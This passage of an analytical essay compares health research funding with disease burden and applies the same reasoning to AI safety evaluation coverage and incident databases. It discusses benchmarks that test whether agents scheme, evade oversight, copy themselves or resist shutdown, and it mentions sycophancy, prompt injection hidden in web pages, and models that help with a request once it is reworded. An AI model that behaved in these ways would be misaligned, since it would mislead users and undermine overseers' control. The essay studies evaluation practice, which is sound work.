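*How does academia respond to the burden of infectious and parasitic disease?* (Zhao, Wang and Zhang, 2022) is more hopeful. It studied about 394,000 papers from 2000 to 2019 and found that research had responded to the burden of these diseases, with growing efforts in the countries that suffer most from them. Schmallenbach and colleagues also found that sub-Saharan Africa had shifted its research towards the infections, birth complications and nutritional deficiencies that burden it most. The global gap can still persist, because even a large change in the priorities of low-income countries, which produce only 0.6% of the world's papers, barely changes the total.

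Schmallenbach and colleagues project that the mismatch between research and disease burden will widen again, growing by about half from 2021 to 2050 if past trends continue, because research isn't following the global rise of chronic diseases. Losing US public funding for research led from other countries would make the mismatch worse. Of the papers led from sub-Saharan Africa on HIV/AIDS and other sexually transmitted infections, 41% acknowledged such funding. AI testing could develop a similar gap if evaluators mostly test the languages and uses of the countries where they work.

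Even a complete list of diseases would hide some causes of harm. The Global Burden of Disease study assigns each death to a single disease or injury so that no death is counted twice. Wang points out that when someone dies with both HIV and tuberculosis, the death counts under HIV and adds nothing to the case for tuberculosis research. Smoking damages health through lung cancer, heart disease and several other conditions, and a study of how to help people quit could be classified under all of them or none. Wang argues that such lists steer money towards biomedical research and away from public health.

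The burden study estimates the harm from risk factors such as smoking in a separate analysis, but the funding comparisons don't use it. A second comparison organised by cause would help. An AI audit would also need a comparison by cause, since a chatbot's tendency to agree with its users could contribute to both bad medical advice and delusions.

### Burden is not the same as benefit

Even with perfect burden figures, a funder might do more good by spending less on a large problem and more on a smaller one, if the smaller one is easier to make progress on. Philip Kitcher, the philosopher whose principle Wang criticises, allows for this by "waiving considerations of tractability", but a funder with a fixed budget has to take tractability into account.

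The Institute of Medicine recognised this in 1998. According to Ballreich and colleagues, its report gave NIH five criteria for setting priorities: public health needs, research quality, scientific opportunity, a diversified portfolio and adequate infrastructure. Only the first directly concerns burden, so a funder that followed all five well probably wouldn't have a budget that closely matched DALYs. But a funder can use such a list to defend almost any budget unless someone specifies how much each criterion counts.

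Ranking by avertable burden is more precise. Avertable burden is the part of a disease's burden that further effort could prevent. For a research project, a simple version would be:

expected DALYs averted = burden × chance of success × share of burden that success would remove

In a made-up example, one disease causes a million DALYs a year and another causes 100,000. A $10 million project on the first has a 1% chance of producing a treatment that would remove 5% of the burden, for an expected reduction of 500 DALYs a year. A project on the second with the same budget has a 20% chance of producing a treatment that would remove 30%, for an expected reduction of 6,000. The second project's expected benefit is twelve times as large, although its disease has a tenth of the burden.

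Applying existing knowledge sometimes does more for health than new research. Road injuries cause 2–3% of the global burden of disease, but Wang suggests that safer roads and enforcement of seat-belt laws may reduce them more than a matching share of the medical research budget would. Yegros-Yegros and colleagues make a similar point about complications of pregnancy and birth. Doctors already know how to treat some of these, and the women who die often couldn't get the treatment. Viergever would therefore have funders consider a health problem's size, whether it needs new knowledge or products, and what research others are already doing. The last point matters a great deal because companies pay for about 60% of health research.

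The case against relying on avertable burden is mostly practical. Nobody knows the chance of a discovery in advance, and the scientists best placed to estimate it are often applying for the money. Research can also have unexpected benefits. Carter and Gevorkian note that HIV research helped lead to treatments for hepatitis C, which a forecast of its benefit to HIV patients would have missed. A funder that always chose the largest expected gain might also never help people with severe diseases that are hard to study.

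Avertable burden is still a better target than total burden, as long as the funder treats the estimates as rough. For AI, that target would favour tests whose results could change what a developer does.

### Low burden can be an achievement

Measles causes little burden in a country where nearly all children get the vaccine. If that country allocated its health budget according to current burden, it would spend almost nothing on measles, vaccination would fall and the disease would return. Schmallenbach and colleagues cite the resurgence of measles in the United States as an example of how quickly such progress can be lost.

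A condition can go from looking underfunded to looking overfunded because its burden fell. In 1996, perinatal conditions had the second-largest funding shortfall among the 29 conditions in the original study, at $124 million in 2006 dollars. By 2006 they had the third-largest surplus, at $297 million. Gillum and colleagues found that funding for these conditions had grown only about as fast as the overall NIH budget, while their DALYs had fallen by 55%. A reader who saw only the 2006 ranking might think that NIH had been unusually generous. Some of the fall in DALYs may reflect different data, since the earlier study used burden estimates for a wider group of countries.

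Success against a disease doesn't always justify keeping its funding in place. Carter and Gevorkian suggest that breast cancer looks overfunded because treatment improved greatly and funders didn't then move money to other diseases. Whether they should have moved it depends on what would happen if the funded work stopped. Countries could stop routine smallpox vaccination once the disease was gone, but they can't stop vaccinating against measles. It also depends on what the money funds, because maintaining vaccination is a separate expense from research on a new vaccine.

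The right comparison is therefore with the burden that would exist without the current effort, which is hard to estimate because nobody observes it directly. Past outbreaks and places with low vaccination rates can provide some evidence. The safeguards that keep harmful answers from AI models rare may need retesting with each release.

### Harm that has not happened yet

COVID-19 had caused no disease burden before late 2019, so a research budget based on past burden would have given it nothing. By 2021, the disease category that includes it had risen from about 8% of global DALYs to 16%. Researchers responded very quickly, but research that starts after an outbreak comes too late to help the first victims. Wang describes concerns that the sudden switch to COVID-19 took money and expertise from other fields.

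Comparing funding with current disease burden can make planning ahead look like a mistake. In 1996 pneumonia received $52 million less than predicted from its burden, and in 2006 it received $27 million more. Gillum and colleagues think that the US response to the anthrax attacks of 2001 and the SARS outbreak of 2002 may have helped raise its funding. Much of that money was meant for attacks and epidemics that might never come, so current DALYs could not justify it.

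Pandemic planners deal with this by estimating an expected annual loss. They multiply the size of each possible loss by its chance of happening in a given year, then add up the results. If a pandemic that costs $25 trillion has a 2% chance of starting each year, it adds $500 billion to the total, even though most years will pass without one.

Victoria Fan, Dean Jamison and Lawrence Summers published an estimate of this kind in *Pandemic Risk* (2018). They modelled how likely influenza pandemics of different severity were, then estimated the monetary value of both the deaths and the lost income. Their expected loss was about $500 billion a year, or 0.6% of global income, with about 720,000 expected deaths a year. Most of the loss came from rare, severe pandemics, so the figure is useful but sensitive to how likely those are. If they were half as likely as the model assumed, the loss from them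 would be about half as large, and there have been only a handful of severe pandemics to check the assumption against.

An expected loss can justify budgeting for a known threat before it causes any burden. To cover threats that nobody can name, the World Health Organization added "Disease X" in 2018 to its list of priority diseases for research. The entry stands for a serious epidemic caused by something not yet known to infect people. It has no burden and no meaningful probability, but it gives funders a reason to pay for tools that could work against many diseases, such as quickly adaptable vaccine methods. Viergever had noted five years earlier that such general-purpose technologies tended to get less attention than drugs and vaccines for particular diseases.

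AI testers could similarly reserve part of their budget for open-ended searches for failures nobody has listed. Health methods for estimating expected losses are harder to apply to AI, because pandemic modellers can draw on past outbreaks, whereas estimates of an AI catastrophe rely much more on expert judgement.

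## Counting what AI safety evaluations cover

Researchers who want to know how much effort AI testing puts into each risk usually count evaluations, because the field has no equivalent of the NIH's published figures on spending by disease. They collect a set of benchmarks, reports or papers, sort them with a risk taxonomy (a list of risk categories), and count how many fall into each category.

Counts of what AI safety evaluations cover depend heavily on what researchers collect and how they sort it. Six recent studies made such different choices that some reached opposite conclusions about the same risk.

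### Most benchmarks test for known failures

Yu and colleagues found the 210 safety benchmarks in their review by searching conference proceedings and preprints. They looked for papers with the word "benchmark" and a safety term, such as "bias", "privacy" or "red teaming", in the title or abstract, and read the results in batches. After 160 benchmarks, they were no longer finding new kinds of method, and they continued to 210 to make sure.

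They sorted the benchmarks by how much people already knew about the failure each one looks for:

| What the benchmark looks for | Benchmarks | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Known failures, mostly with test cases fixed in advance | 170 | 81% |
| New forms of an expected failure, such as new ways around a model's safeguards | 33 | 16% |
| Failures that researchers know from other fields but safety testers usually overlook | 5 | 2% |
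| Failures nobody foresaw | 2 | 1% |

One of the two benchmarks in the last row used test questions written by a language model, and these revealed behaviours such as sycophancy, a tendency to tell users what they want to hear. The other put several AI agents together and showed that they could start to follow one another.

The low count of papers that look for unexpected failures may reflect the limits of benchmarks more than the amount of open-ended searching. A benchmark needs test items and a scoring rule, and both are hard to write for a failure that nobody has thought of. People who want to find unexpected failures often use red-teaming instead and may never publish a benchmark. The search kept only papers that introduced a benchmark, so it would have missed that work.

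The sampling method also affects how reliable the percentages are. Reading until nothing new turns up is a good way to discover which kinds of benchmark exist, but it isn't designed to estimate how common each kind is. Yu and colleagues describe their counts as indicative, not precise. A split as lopsided as 170 to 2 would probably still be lopsided in a better sample, though the exact percentages might change.

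Even for known failures, most tests are narrow. Of the 210 benchmarks, 186 use a fixed dataset and 143 rely on single exchanges with the model, which can't show what happens over a long conversation. Only 72 state which risks they leave out. An auditor who sorts benchmarks by the risk each is said to measure will therefore tend to overstate how well the field covers that risk.

### A very large count from six benchmarks

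The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks developers to consider a long list of things a model might be able to do or tend to do. *Bench-2-CoP* (Prandi, Suriani and colleagues, 2025) measures how well common benchmarks cover that list, which it divides into 13 capabilities, such as hacking, and 9 tendencies, such as discrimination.

They gathered 194,955 benchmark questions and had Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model, label each one with every capability and tendency it tests. To check the labels, experts reviewed 597 of the questions by hand. The model's agreement with the experts was 0.75 for capabilities and 0.82 for tendencies, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

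On average, 61.6% of a benchmark's questions tested for hallucination, which means presenting false or unsupported information as fact, while 31.2% tested for unreliable performance and 17.2% for bias. These shares overlap because a question can have several labels. In the whole collection, only 31 questions concerned hacking and only 17 concerned chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. No question tested whether a model could evade human oversight, copy or improve itself, or do AI research.

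The paper describes the 61.6% as a share of the questions relevant to the code, but its counts produce that figure only if the denominator includes every question in each benchmark.

Nearly 200,000 questions sounds comprehensive, but they come from just six benchmarks:

| Benchmark | What it asks about | Questions |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Exam subjects, from law to physics | 115,700 |
| BBQ | Social stereotypes | 58,492 |
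| CommonsenseQA | Everyday knowledge | 10,962 |
| Big Bench Hard | Difficult reasoning tasks | 6,511 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Very hard questions written by experts | 2,500 |
| TruthfulQA | Common misconceptions | 790 |

Four of these are general tests of knowledge or reasoning, so they are unlikely to include a question about whether a model can copy itself to another computer.

The total is also inflated. MMLU's public release contains 14,042 test questions, 1,531 validation questions and 285 worked examples. It also includes 99,842 auxiliary training questions taken from other datasets, which developers don't use to score their models. Together these come to exactly 115,700, so about half of all the questions in the study are not test questions. Most of BBQ's 58,492 questions are close variations on others, because they come from a few hundred templates filled in with different social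 groups.

This affects the raw totals a great deal but the main findings much less. The 61.6% is an average across the six benchmarks, so TruthfulQA counts as much as MMLU even though it is smaller. Even if removing the training questions changed MMLU's share of hallucination questions to 0% or 100%, the average would stay between 49% and 66%. Any count of zero would also stay at zero after duplicates were removed.

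The choice of benchmarks has a much larger effect. Bias accounts for 29% of the pooled questions, which makes it look like one of the best-tested risks. Without the BBQ benchmark, it accounts for about 1%.

Some of the labels are doubtful. A wrong answer to an MMLU history question would count as a hallucination, though the model might just not know the answer. Gemini labelled 1,852 questions in Humanity's Last Exam as tests of whether a model uses its abilities harmfully, and it is hard to see how an exam question could test that. The experts checked only 30 questions from that benchmark, so the overall agreement scores are weak evidence that these labels are right.

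Finally, Prandi and colleagues grouped the labels under the four large-scale risks that the code emphasises. Harmful manipulation accounted for 88.2% of the questions and loss of control for 0.4%. But they had counted every question about hallucination or bias as manipulation. Only 642 questions, 0.3% of the total, tested a model's ability to persuade, manipulate or deceive. Manipulation is therefore either the best-covered of the four risks or one of the worst covered, depending on whether questions about hallucination and bias count towards it.

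### Neglected, or just not in the sample?

In *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, Li, Fung and colleagues (2026) collected 40 benchmarks that test AI agents, which are systems that can use tools and take actions as well as write text. The benchmarks were published between April 2023 and March 2026. The researchers rated how well the benchmarks cover each of ten risks.

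Their category for autonomy and control includes agents that scheme, copy themselves or resist being shut down. They rated its coverage as moderate to high, whereas Prandi and colleagues had found no questions on evading oversight or self-replication. Some of the difference arose because several of the agent benchmarks came out after the earlier study. Most of it probably comes from which benchmarks each study sampled, since testing whether an agent resists shutdown usually requires an agent and something to shut down, and MMLU and BBQ include neither.

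The two studies' results also differ on reliability, but in the opposite direction. Reliability was the second most common label in the six general benchmarks, while robustness and reliability got the lowest rating of all ten agent risks. Exam questions can show how often a model gets facts wrong, but few benchmarks test what happens when an agent makes up an account number and sends money to it.

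Weapons are a similar case. Prandi and colleagues first surveyed which benchmarks five large developers report using, and found tests from SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, that both OpenAI and Anthropic use. They didn't include those tests in their six benchmarks. They also acknowledge that companies commission confidential testing from outside groups such as METR. Their result is good evidence that the most familiar public benchmarks can't demonstrate compliance with the code, but it does little to show that developers neglect biological weapons, which are a priority in most of their safety frameworks.

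The study by Reuel and colleagues has the opposite gap. It examined developers' reports for seven social impacts, including bias, privacy and environmental harm. The researchers also reviewed joint evaluation reports from the UK's AI Security Institute, METR and Apollo Research, another independent evaluator, but excluded them because those reports cover subjects such as biosecurity. A developer that tested thoroughly for weapons risks but never for bias would therefore appear in this study to have done no testing.

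Within those seven impacts, the gaps are large:

| Social impact | Developer release reports that said nothing about it | Outside evaluations |
|---|---|---|
| Bias and stereotypes | 67% | 465 |
| Sensitive content, such as hate speech | 50% | 1,388 |
| Unequal performance across groups | 65% | 386 |
| Environmental costs | 59% | 154 |
| Privacy | 83% | 162 |
| Financial costs | 54% | 164 |
| Data and moderation labour | 92% | 0 |

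The outside figures count each model separately, so one study can contribute many evaluations. About half of these evaluations concern sensitive content. In interviews, one person at a company said sensitive content was easier to define and measure than most other social impacts. Another interviewee said companies focus on toxic output because it can damage their reputation.

Unlike the other rows, the bottom row has a zero mostly because outsiders lack access. Only 8% of developers' reports mention the people who label training data and moderate content, and outsiders produced no evaluations of their working conditions. An outsider can test a chatbot for bias by talking to it, but can't find out that way who labelled its training data or what they earned.

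The developers' average of 0.77 out of 3 for detail appears to include results they published after release, because the reports that companies released with their models averaged 0.56. These scores measure how fully a test was described, so a badly designed test could still earn a 3.

Developers can report more when they choose to. Their average score for reporting environmental costs fell from 2.25 in the third quarter of 2022 to 0.18 three years later. These averages cover only 4 and 11 models, but the decline also appears within individual companies. One interviewee explained that the environment had become "a touchy subject".

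In all of these studies, some risks look neglected because the sample was unlikely to include tests for them. A low count is good evidence of neglect only if the sample could have included tests for that risk. The choice of categories can also hide neglect. The ten agent risks in the study by Li and colleagues do not include bias or users' emotional dependence on a chatbot, so the study could not show that either was neglected. Similarly, health comparisons leave out diseases that have no burden estimate.

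### Counting papers

Another approach is to count research papers, which can include work that never becomes a benchmark. In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) collected 9,439 generative AI papers published between January 2020 and March 2025 by five large companies and six US universities. They used a language model to help identify 1,178 of them as safety and reliability research. When a paper had authors from several institutions, they credited each institution with a fraction of the paper.

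The companies' safety papers increasingly focused on alignment (training models to behave as intended) and on testing models before release. The universities produced most of the research on bias.

The team also searched titles and abstracts for words about risky uses of AI and harms that had already led to lawsuits or public concern. These topics appeared in 4% of the companies' papers and 6% of the universities'. The universities published a little over twice as many papers as the companies overall, but about six times as many on medical settings (53 against 9) and misinformation (53 against 8). Only 6 company papers and 16 university papers dealt with behavioural topics such as persuasion and sycophancy, and none covered addiction or the relationships people form with chatbots.

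The 4% and 6% are shares of all generative AI papers, most of which weren't about safety. Strauss and colleagues also give the percentage of papers on each topic that count as safety research. Based on those percentages, roughly one in six safety papers dealt with at least one of the topics. That may still be too few, but it is much higher than 4%.

The keywords probably missed some relevant work too. A paper counted as medical only if it mentioned hospitals, health insurance or clinicians, and a paper about chatbots that tell patients to take the wrong dose could easily mention none of these. By contrast, the word "financial" alone put a paper in the finance category, where only 18% of the papers were safety research.

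Counting papers also measures what an organisation publishes, which may differ a great deal from what it does. The researchers excluded system cards, where developers report many of their tests, and noted signs that companies were keeping more of their research private. A company with a large internal team working on misinformation would look the same in this count as a company with no such team if it published none of that work.

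The researchers also counted citations, which show a paper's influence but are an even less stable measure of effort. The database omitted one OpenAI paper with about 13,000 citations, and including it would have raised the company's total of 17,709 by almost three-quarters.

### How much a covered risk is really covered

A count can show that a risk has a test, but not whether the test is any good. To examine test quality, Li and colleagues compared how 12 models ranked on four agent benchmarks. Agreement between the rankings was 0.10 on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (identical), which is no better than chance.

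Some disagreement is natural because the four benchmarks covered three different risks. A model may be good at refusing a user's harmful request but bad at ignoring malicious instructions hidden in a web page. Still, anyone who ran only one of these benchmarks could get a very misleading idea of which agents are safest.

The 40 benchmarks also share design weaknesses, so having 40 of them is less useful than it sounds. Only five use a live system or real tools in an isolated copy of a computer environment, and most of the rest use simplified test settings. Li and colleagues found that the more realistic benchmarks tended to report more unsafe behaviour. 24 of the 40 measure safety without checking whether the agent still does its job, so an agent that refused every request would get a perfect score.

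In *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence*, Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026) selected 1,188 items from 19 public benchmarks and used them to test 18 models on the four large-scale risks in the EU code. Their selection shows that public tests for weapons and loss of control exist, even though the six general benchmarks had almost none.

A separate AI model reworded each item and also placed it in an invented work setting, with its own documents and conversation history. Scores based only on each tested model's worst response to each item were about 15 to 37 points lower, out of 100, than the model's average safety score.

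Part of that drop is inevitable, because the worst of several results is nearly always below their average. The rewriting also changed what some of the questions test. A person compared a sample of 96 rewritten items with the originals and found that 83% still tested the same harm, but only 67% of the manipulation items did. The effect of wording is therefore probably smaller than the drop. Still, a model that refuses a request in one form and helps with it in another is not safe, and a benchmark that tests each request in only one wording may miss this.

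The dashboard also has much more evidence on some risks than on others. Two AI models both graded 6,605 responses about manipulation but only 550 about loss of control. These figures give only a rough idea of the balance because they count responses rather than test items and exclude automatically scored questions. Emmerson and colleagues acknowledge that coverage is uneven.

Even so, each developer's overall score is the average of its scores on the four risks. Loss of control counts as much as manipulation, though it has about a twelfth of the jointly graded evidence. It may be reasonable to treat the four risks as equally important, but no benchmark can establish that they are. Users may also not notice that the overall score depends on this judgement. In a survey of 21 people who tried the dashboard, 20 said they understood what the scores meant, but only 10 said they understood what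 the scores did not represent.

### Questions, benchmarks, papers or money

The choice of unit can reverse the result of an audit. In a made-up example, biased hiring advice from chatbots and unauthorized payments by agents each cause half of all known harm. Testers have one large bias benchmark, which they generated from templates with little effort, and three small payment benchmarks, each with realistic tasks that took months to build.

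| Unit of effort | Biased hiring advice | Unauthorised payments | Effort-to-burden ratio, hiring | Effort-to-burden ratio, payments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test items | 49,900 (99.8%) | 100 (0.2%) | 2.0 | 0.004 |
| Benchmarks | 1 (25%) | 3 (75%) | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Money | $100,000 (10%) | $900,000 (90%) | 0.2 | 1.8 |

The rows describe the same testing, but they measure effort differently. Payments get almost no effort when it is measured by the number of test items, but nine times as much as hiring advice when it is measured by money.

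Test items are probably the worst of these units, because a program can easily turn one template into hundreds of questions, while a single task for an agent may need its own simulated bank or email system. Items are still useful for comparing tests of the same type or working out how precisely a benchmark can measure a failure rate.

Counting each benchmark once keeps the longest ones from dominating the total, but it gives TruthfulQA's 790 questions the same weight as BBQ's 58,492. The count also doesn't reflect whether developers use the benchmarks. In the survey by Prandi and colleagues, all five developers reported results on MMLU, but only two did on BBQ. A benchmark that no developer runs shows that its creators cared about a risk, but it doesn't test the models people use. An audit of one company should count the tests it ran, and an audit of the field could count both the tests that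 exist and how often developers run them.

Counting papers can capture early work on risks that nobody yet knows how to benchmark. But it over-represents universities, where people need to publish, compared with companies and government institutes, which may have good reasons to keep a test secret. Publishing the details of a test of a model's knowledge of biological weapons could help someone build a weapon, or let developers train their models on the answers.

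Money and staff time are the closest measures of what evaluators give up when they choose one test over another, but none of these six studies measured either by risk. Even if they had, spending would partly reflect the price of the method each risk requires, since a laboratory study with human volunteers costs far more than an automated set of questions. Staff hours would miss the growing amount of testing that AI agents do, including much of the analysis of the Hugging Face break-in.

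Until better figures are available, an auditor could calculate each ratio using at least two units and see whether the result holds. If a risk looks neglected whether the auditor counts benchmarks, papers or test runs, the finding is fairly reliable. If it looks neglected only when counting test items, that may just be because those items take a lot of work to write.

Developers could make this much easier by publishing the percentage of their testing budget that goes to each risk, without revealing the total. They would have the same problem NIH has with basic science, because some work doesn't belong to any single risk. Someone who spends a month attacking a model's safeguards may be protecting against weapons, fraud and child abuse at the same time. Giving that work its own row would be better than guessing how to divide it between risks.

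## What incident records say about harm

To judge whether testing effort goes to the right risks, an auditor also needs a measure of harm. AI has no equivalent of the DALY, so most people start with incident databases, public collections of reported cases in which AI caused or nearly caused harm. These databases are the best public evidence of which failures have hurt people, but they mostly record what journalists noticed, which can differ greatly from what happened.

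### Where the records come from

Anyone can submit a news story or other report to the AI Incident Database, which opened in 2020, and human editors decide whether AI played a large enough part to include it. *The AI incident disclosure shadow* (Chincholikar and Chawla, 2026) reports that the database held 1,597 incidents on 27 July 2026. In September, the database added an incident involving an Australian patient whose doctor used AI software to take notes. The software wrongly recorded that the patient used psychedelic mushrooms.

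The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, runs a far more automated monitor. Its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes a news service that processes over 150,000 articles a day and groups them into events. Language models then sort the events that mention AI into incidents (actual harm), hazards (harm that could plausibly have followed) and everything else. The software keeps adding articles to an event for four days. Later articles are likely to appear as a separate event, so a lawsuit filed months after a death could count as a new incident.

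Both collections are growing quickly. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* reports 362 incidents in the AI Incident Database for 2025, up from 233 in 2024 and fewer than 100 a year until 2022. The OECD's monitor peaked at 435 incidents in January 2026. Its six-month average was 326 a month, nearly as many as the AI Incident Database recorded in all of 2025.

In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) combined these two sources with a third, the AIAAIC Repository, and merged the duplicates. This left 9,001 incidents from January 2016 to September 2026, 6,129 of which came only from the OECD's monitor. The AI Incident Database alone therefore covers a small part of even the publicly known cases.

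The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker* takes its cases from the AI Incident Database. It uses a language model to read the reports, sort each incident into a risk category and rate how bad the harm was. The initiative reports that the model agrees with expert consensus about as well as two experts agree with each other. But it notes in *How is AI harming us?* that a systematic validation study isn't finished, so small differences between categories may not mean much.

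### Misuse is the largest category

Giudici, Sarabia and Vei (2026), in *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids*, used the tracker's data from 10 June 2026, which covered 1,498 incidents:

| Domain | Typical cases | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious actors | Fraud, disinformation, cyberattacks | 567 | 38% |
| AI system safety, failures and limitations | Machines that injure workers or passengers | 314 | 21% |
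| Discrimination and toxicity | Biased decisions, hateful content | 243 | 16% |
| Misinformation | False statements from a chatbot | 196 | 13% |
| Privacy and security | Leaked personal data, security holes | 112 | 7% |
| Human-computer interaction | Relying too much on a chatbot or a driver-assistance system | 42 | 3% |
| Socioeconomic and environmental harms | Lost jobs, concentrated power | 24 | 2% |

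Crime probably ranks first partly because arrests and court cases regularly make news. Four of the five newest entries on the AI Incident Database's home page in September 2026 came from arrests or criminal cases. People who lose money by following a chatbot's bad advice seldom end up in court, so their losses are probably less likely to be reported.

Each incident also goes into just one domain, though many could fit several. If a man takes a dangerous supplement because a chatbot recommended it, the cause could be misinformation or his reliance on the chatbot. The domains are broad too. "Malicious actors" includes both fake celebrity adverts and help with weapons, so a developer that tests only for weapons could appear to cover 38% of incidents while ignoring most of the category. Anyone who uses these counts as shares of total harm should first split them into narrower groups.

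### Weighting by severity

In the data that Giudici and colleagues used, the tracker rates every incident on ten kinds of harm: physical, infrastructure, property, financial, environmental, malicious content, differential treatment, civil rights, democracy and privacy. Each kind gets three ratings from 0 to 5, one for direct harm, one for indirect harm and one for harm that the model infers from the report. That makes 30 ratings per incident and 44,940 in total. (The tracker has since added psychological harm, harm to people's knowledge and beliefs, and child sexual exploitation.)

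Most ratings are low. For direct financial harm, 1,166 of the 1,498 incidents are rated 1, and only 10 are rated 5. The lowest level, "negligible", includes incidents with no reported harm of that kind.

Giudici and colleagues ranked the ten kinds of harm by two scores. The first rises when more incidents have high severity ratings. The second is a version of the Gini index, which economists use to measure inequality, and it rises when incidents are concentrated at a few severity levels.

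| Kind of harm | Severity score, direct harm | Rank | Concentration index | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious content | 0.359 | 1 | 0.359 | 10 |
| Civil rights | 0.316 | 2 | 0.370 | 9 |
| Privacy | 0.311 | 3 | 0.378 | 8 |
| Financial | 0.306 | 4 | 0.391 | 6 |
| Differential treatment | 0.305 | 5 | 0.387 | 7 |
| Democracy | 0.274 | 6 | 0.420 | 5 |
| Physical | 0.273 | 7 | 0.438 | 4 |
| Property | 0.260 | 8 | 0.450 | 3 |
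| Infrastructure | 0.251 | 9 | 0.459 | 2 |
| Environmental | 0.250 | 10 | 0.461 | 1 |

The two rankings are almost exact opposites. Environmental harm ranks first on the concentration index because nearly every incident has the lowest environmental rating. If every incident did, the index would be 0.462, and it is actually 0.461. An earlier version of the tracker had only one incident rated above "negligible" for direct environmental damage.

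In their abstract, Giudici and colleagues highlight the concentration index and suggest that the kinds of harm with the highest values "may warrant closer examination". They later acknowledge that a high value doesn't mean the harm is more severe or more common. That undercuts their suggestion, because the index gives no reason to examine environmental harm before malicious content.

The severity score is more useful, but it doesn't show which kind of harm is worst. The AI Incident Database's *Scalable AI Incident Classification* explains that the levels rank incidents only within one kind of harm, so a 4 for privacy may not be as bad as a 4 for physical injury. The ranking of harms also depends on the data source. In *AI Harmonics*, Vei, Giudici and colleagues (2025) applied a similar score to the AIAAIC Repository and ranked political and physical harms highest. In the tracker's data, democracy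 and physical harm rank sixth and seventh.

Adding up the severity ratings wouldn't measure total harm either, because nobody has established how much worse each level is than the one below. Suppose 90 incidents are rated 2 and 10 are rated 5. If we add the ratings as they are, the milder incidents account for 180 of 230 points, or 78% of the harm. If each level is ten times as bad as the one below, they account for less than 1%. Health researchers settled this kind of question by asking thousands of people to compare health conditions, but nobody has done the same for AI harms.

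### Counts without a denominator

Severity ratings don't solve the problem that incident counts rise with use. The counts also depend on how many cases someone records:

recorded incidents = exposure × harm rate × share recorded

The harm rate is the share of occasions for harm that end in harm. The AI Incident Database's total grew by 55% from 2024 to 2025, but we can't tell from that count alone whether the harm rate changed. If exposure (the number of occasions for harm) also grew by 55% and the editors recorded the same share of cases, the harm rate didn't change. If exposure doubled instead, the harm rate fell by about 22%. If exposure stayed the same, either AI became more harmful or reporters paid more attention to it.

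Santoro (2026), in *The Denominator Problem in AI Governance*, regards the lack of a denominator for incident counts as the most important unsolved measurement problem in the field. For self-driving cars, the obvious denominator is miles driven. For deepfakes, it could be the number of fake videos made or the number of people who saw them, but nobody keeps count of either. An estimated 99% of Fortune 500 companies use software to track job applicants, but nobody knows how many individual hiring decisions AI has influenced.

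Hospitals have better records, yet they would still have to choose what to count. Imagine a hospital where AI contributes to harming 10 patients in a year:

| Denominator | Number in the year | Harms per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Every output the AI produces | 1,000,000 | 1 |
| Every decision in which a clinician responds to an AI recommendation | 50,000 | 20 |
| Every patient visit in which AI is active | 20,000 | 50 |

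The software's seller could advertise the first rate and a critic could quote the last, and both would be accurate. Santoro also wants hospitals to break the figures down by race, gender and insurance status, because one group can have a high rate even when the average is low.

Delays also distort the trend. A Kansas police lieutenant was arrested after using a licence-plate reader to monitor his estranged wife. The AI Incident Database added the case in September 2026, almost four years after local news reported the arrest. Delays differ between kinds of harm. They averaged 170 days for self-driving cars, while the median for deepfakes since 2021 was one day. A recent drop in one category may only mean that its reports haven't arrived yet.

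Press coverage of incidents can also lead to more reports and then more coverage, because it encourages people to look for further cases and submit them. The AI Incident Database published a blog post that described deepfake fraud as "a default business model". Four days later, the *Guardian* ran a headline citing a "study" that found such fraud was happening on an industrial scale.

### A test against mandatory crash reports

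The delay figures and the *Guardian* story come from Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, a paper at the machine-learning conference ICML. They wanted to know whether incident records could at least show what stage a harm has reached, in the way that health agencies track an epidemic with incomplete data. They defined six phases:

| Phase | Meaning |
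|---|---|
| No evidenced occurrence | Nobody has recorded a case, perhaps because nobody noticed one |
| Rare occurrence | Cases are sporadic and very infrequent for the amount of use |
| Rapid expansion and unmitigated | Cases grow faster than use, with no effective controls |
| Endemic and unmitigated | The rate stays high, and controls have made little difference |
| Endemic and mitigated | Cases continue, but at a lower rate and with less severe harm |
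| Rare and mitigated | Cases are infrequent and mild, and controls work |

Self-driving cars made it possible to check the AI Incident Database against mandatory reports. California requires every company that tests them on public roads to report each collision within ten days and its total mileage every year. Abraham and colleagues compared those reports with the database's self-driving incidents over what they say is 85 months, though their dates, January 2019 to February 2025, span 74. The database never had more than 4 incidents in a month, while the state recorded as many as 22 collisions. The correlation between the two was 0.12. It rose to 0.20 after allowing for a two-month delay, but was still not statistically significant.

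They then used fixed rules to assign a phase to each month, once from the database and once from the state's reports. The two phases matched in 13 of the 85 months, or 15.3%, and chance alone would produce 9.7%. Cohen's kappa measures how far agreement exceeds chance, as a share of the most it could:

kappa = (observed − chance) / (1 − chance) = (0.153 − 0.097) / (1 − 0.097) = 0.062

A kappa this close to 0 means that the news-based records and the state's data agree on the phase barely more often than they would by chance. On this evidence, someone with only the news-based records could do little better than guess which phase the state's data showed.

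The test was somewhat harsh, though. In 46 of the 85 months the database had no incidents, so the rules assigned "no evidenced occurrence", which could never match because California had at least one collision every month. In the other 39 months, the phases matched 13 times where chance would give about 8, which is better but still poor. The two sources also don't cover quite the same events. The news-based series appears to include Tesla crashes and some incidents outside California, while the state's reports include minor bumps that no newspaper would cover. The database may do better at recording fatal crashes.

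From December 2020 to November 2024, the number of incidents in the database stayed roughly flat while the cars drove much further, so incidents per million miles fell. This fall isn't visible in the raw count, and it is uncertain, since chance alone would produce a trend at least this strong about 27% of the time (p = 0.274).

Abraham and colleagues had more success when they read the incident reports and applied what they knew about the industry. They set aside the Tesla cases, in which a human was supervising the car, and identified three turning points: the first recorded incident involving Waymo's cars (February 2016), the arrival of Waymo's competitor Cruise (by June 2022), and the accident after which Cruise left the market (October 2023). They note that two of these events line up with the riskiest period in the state's data.

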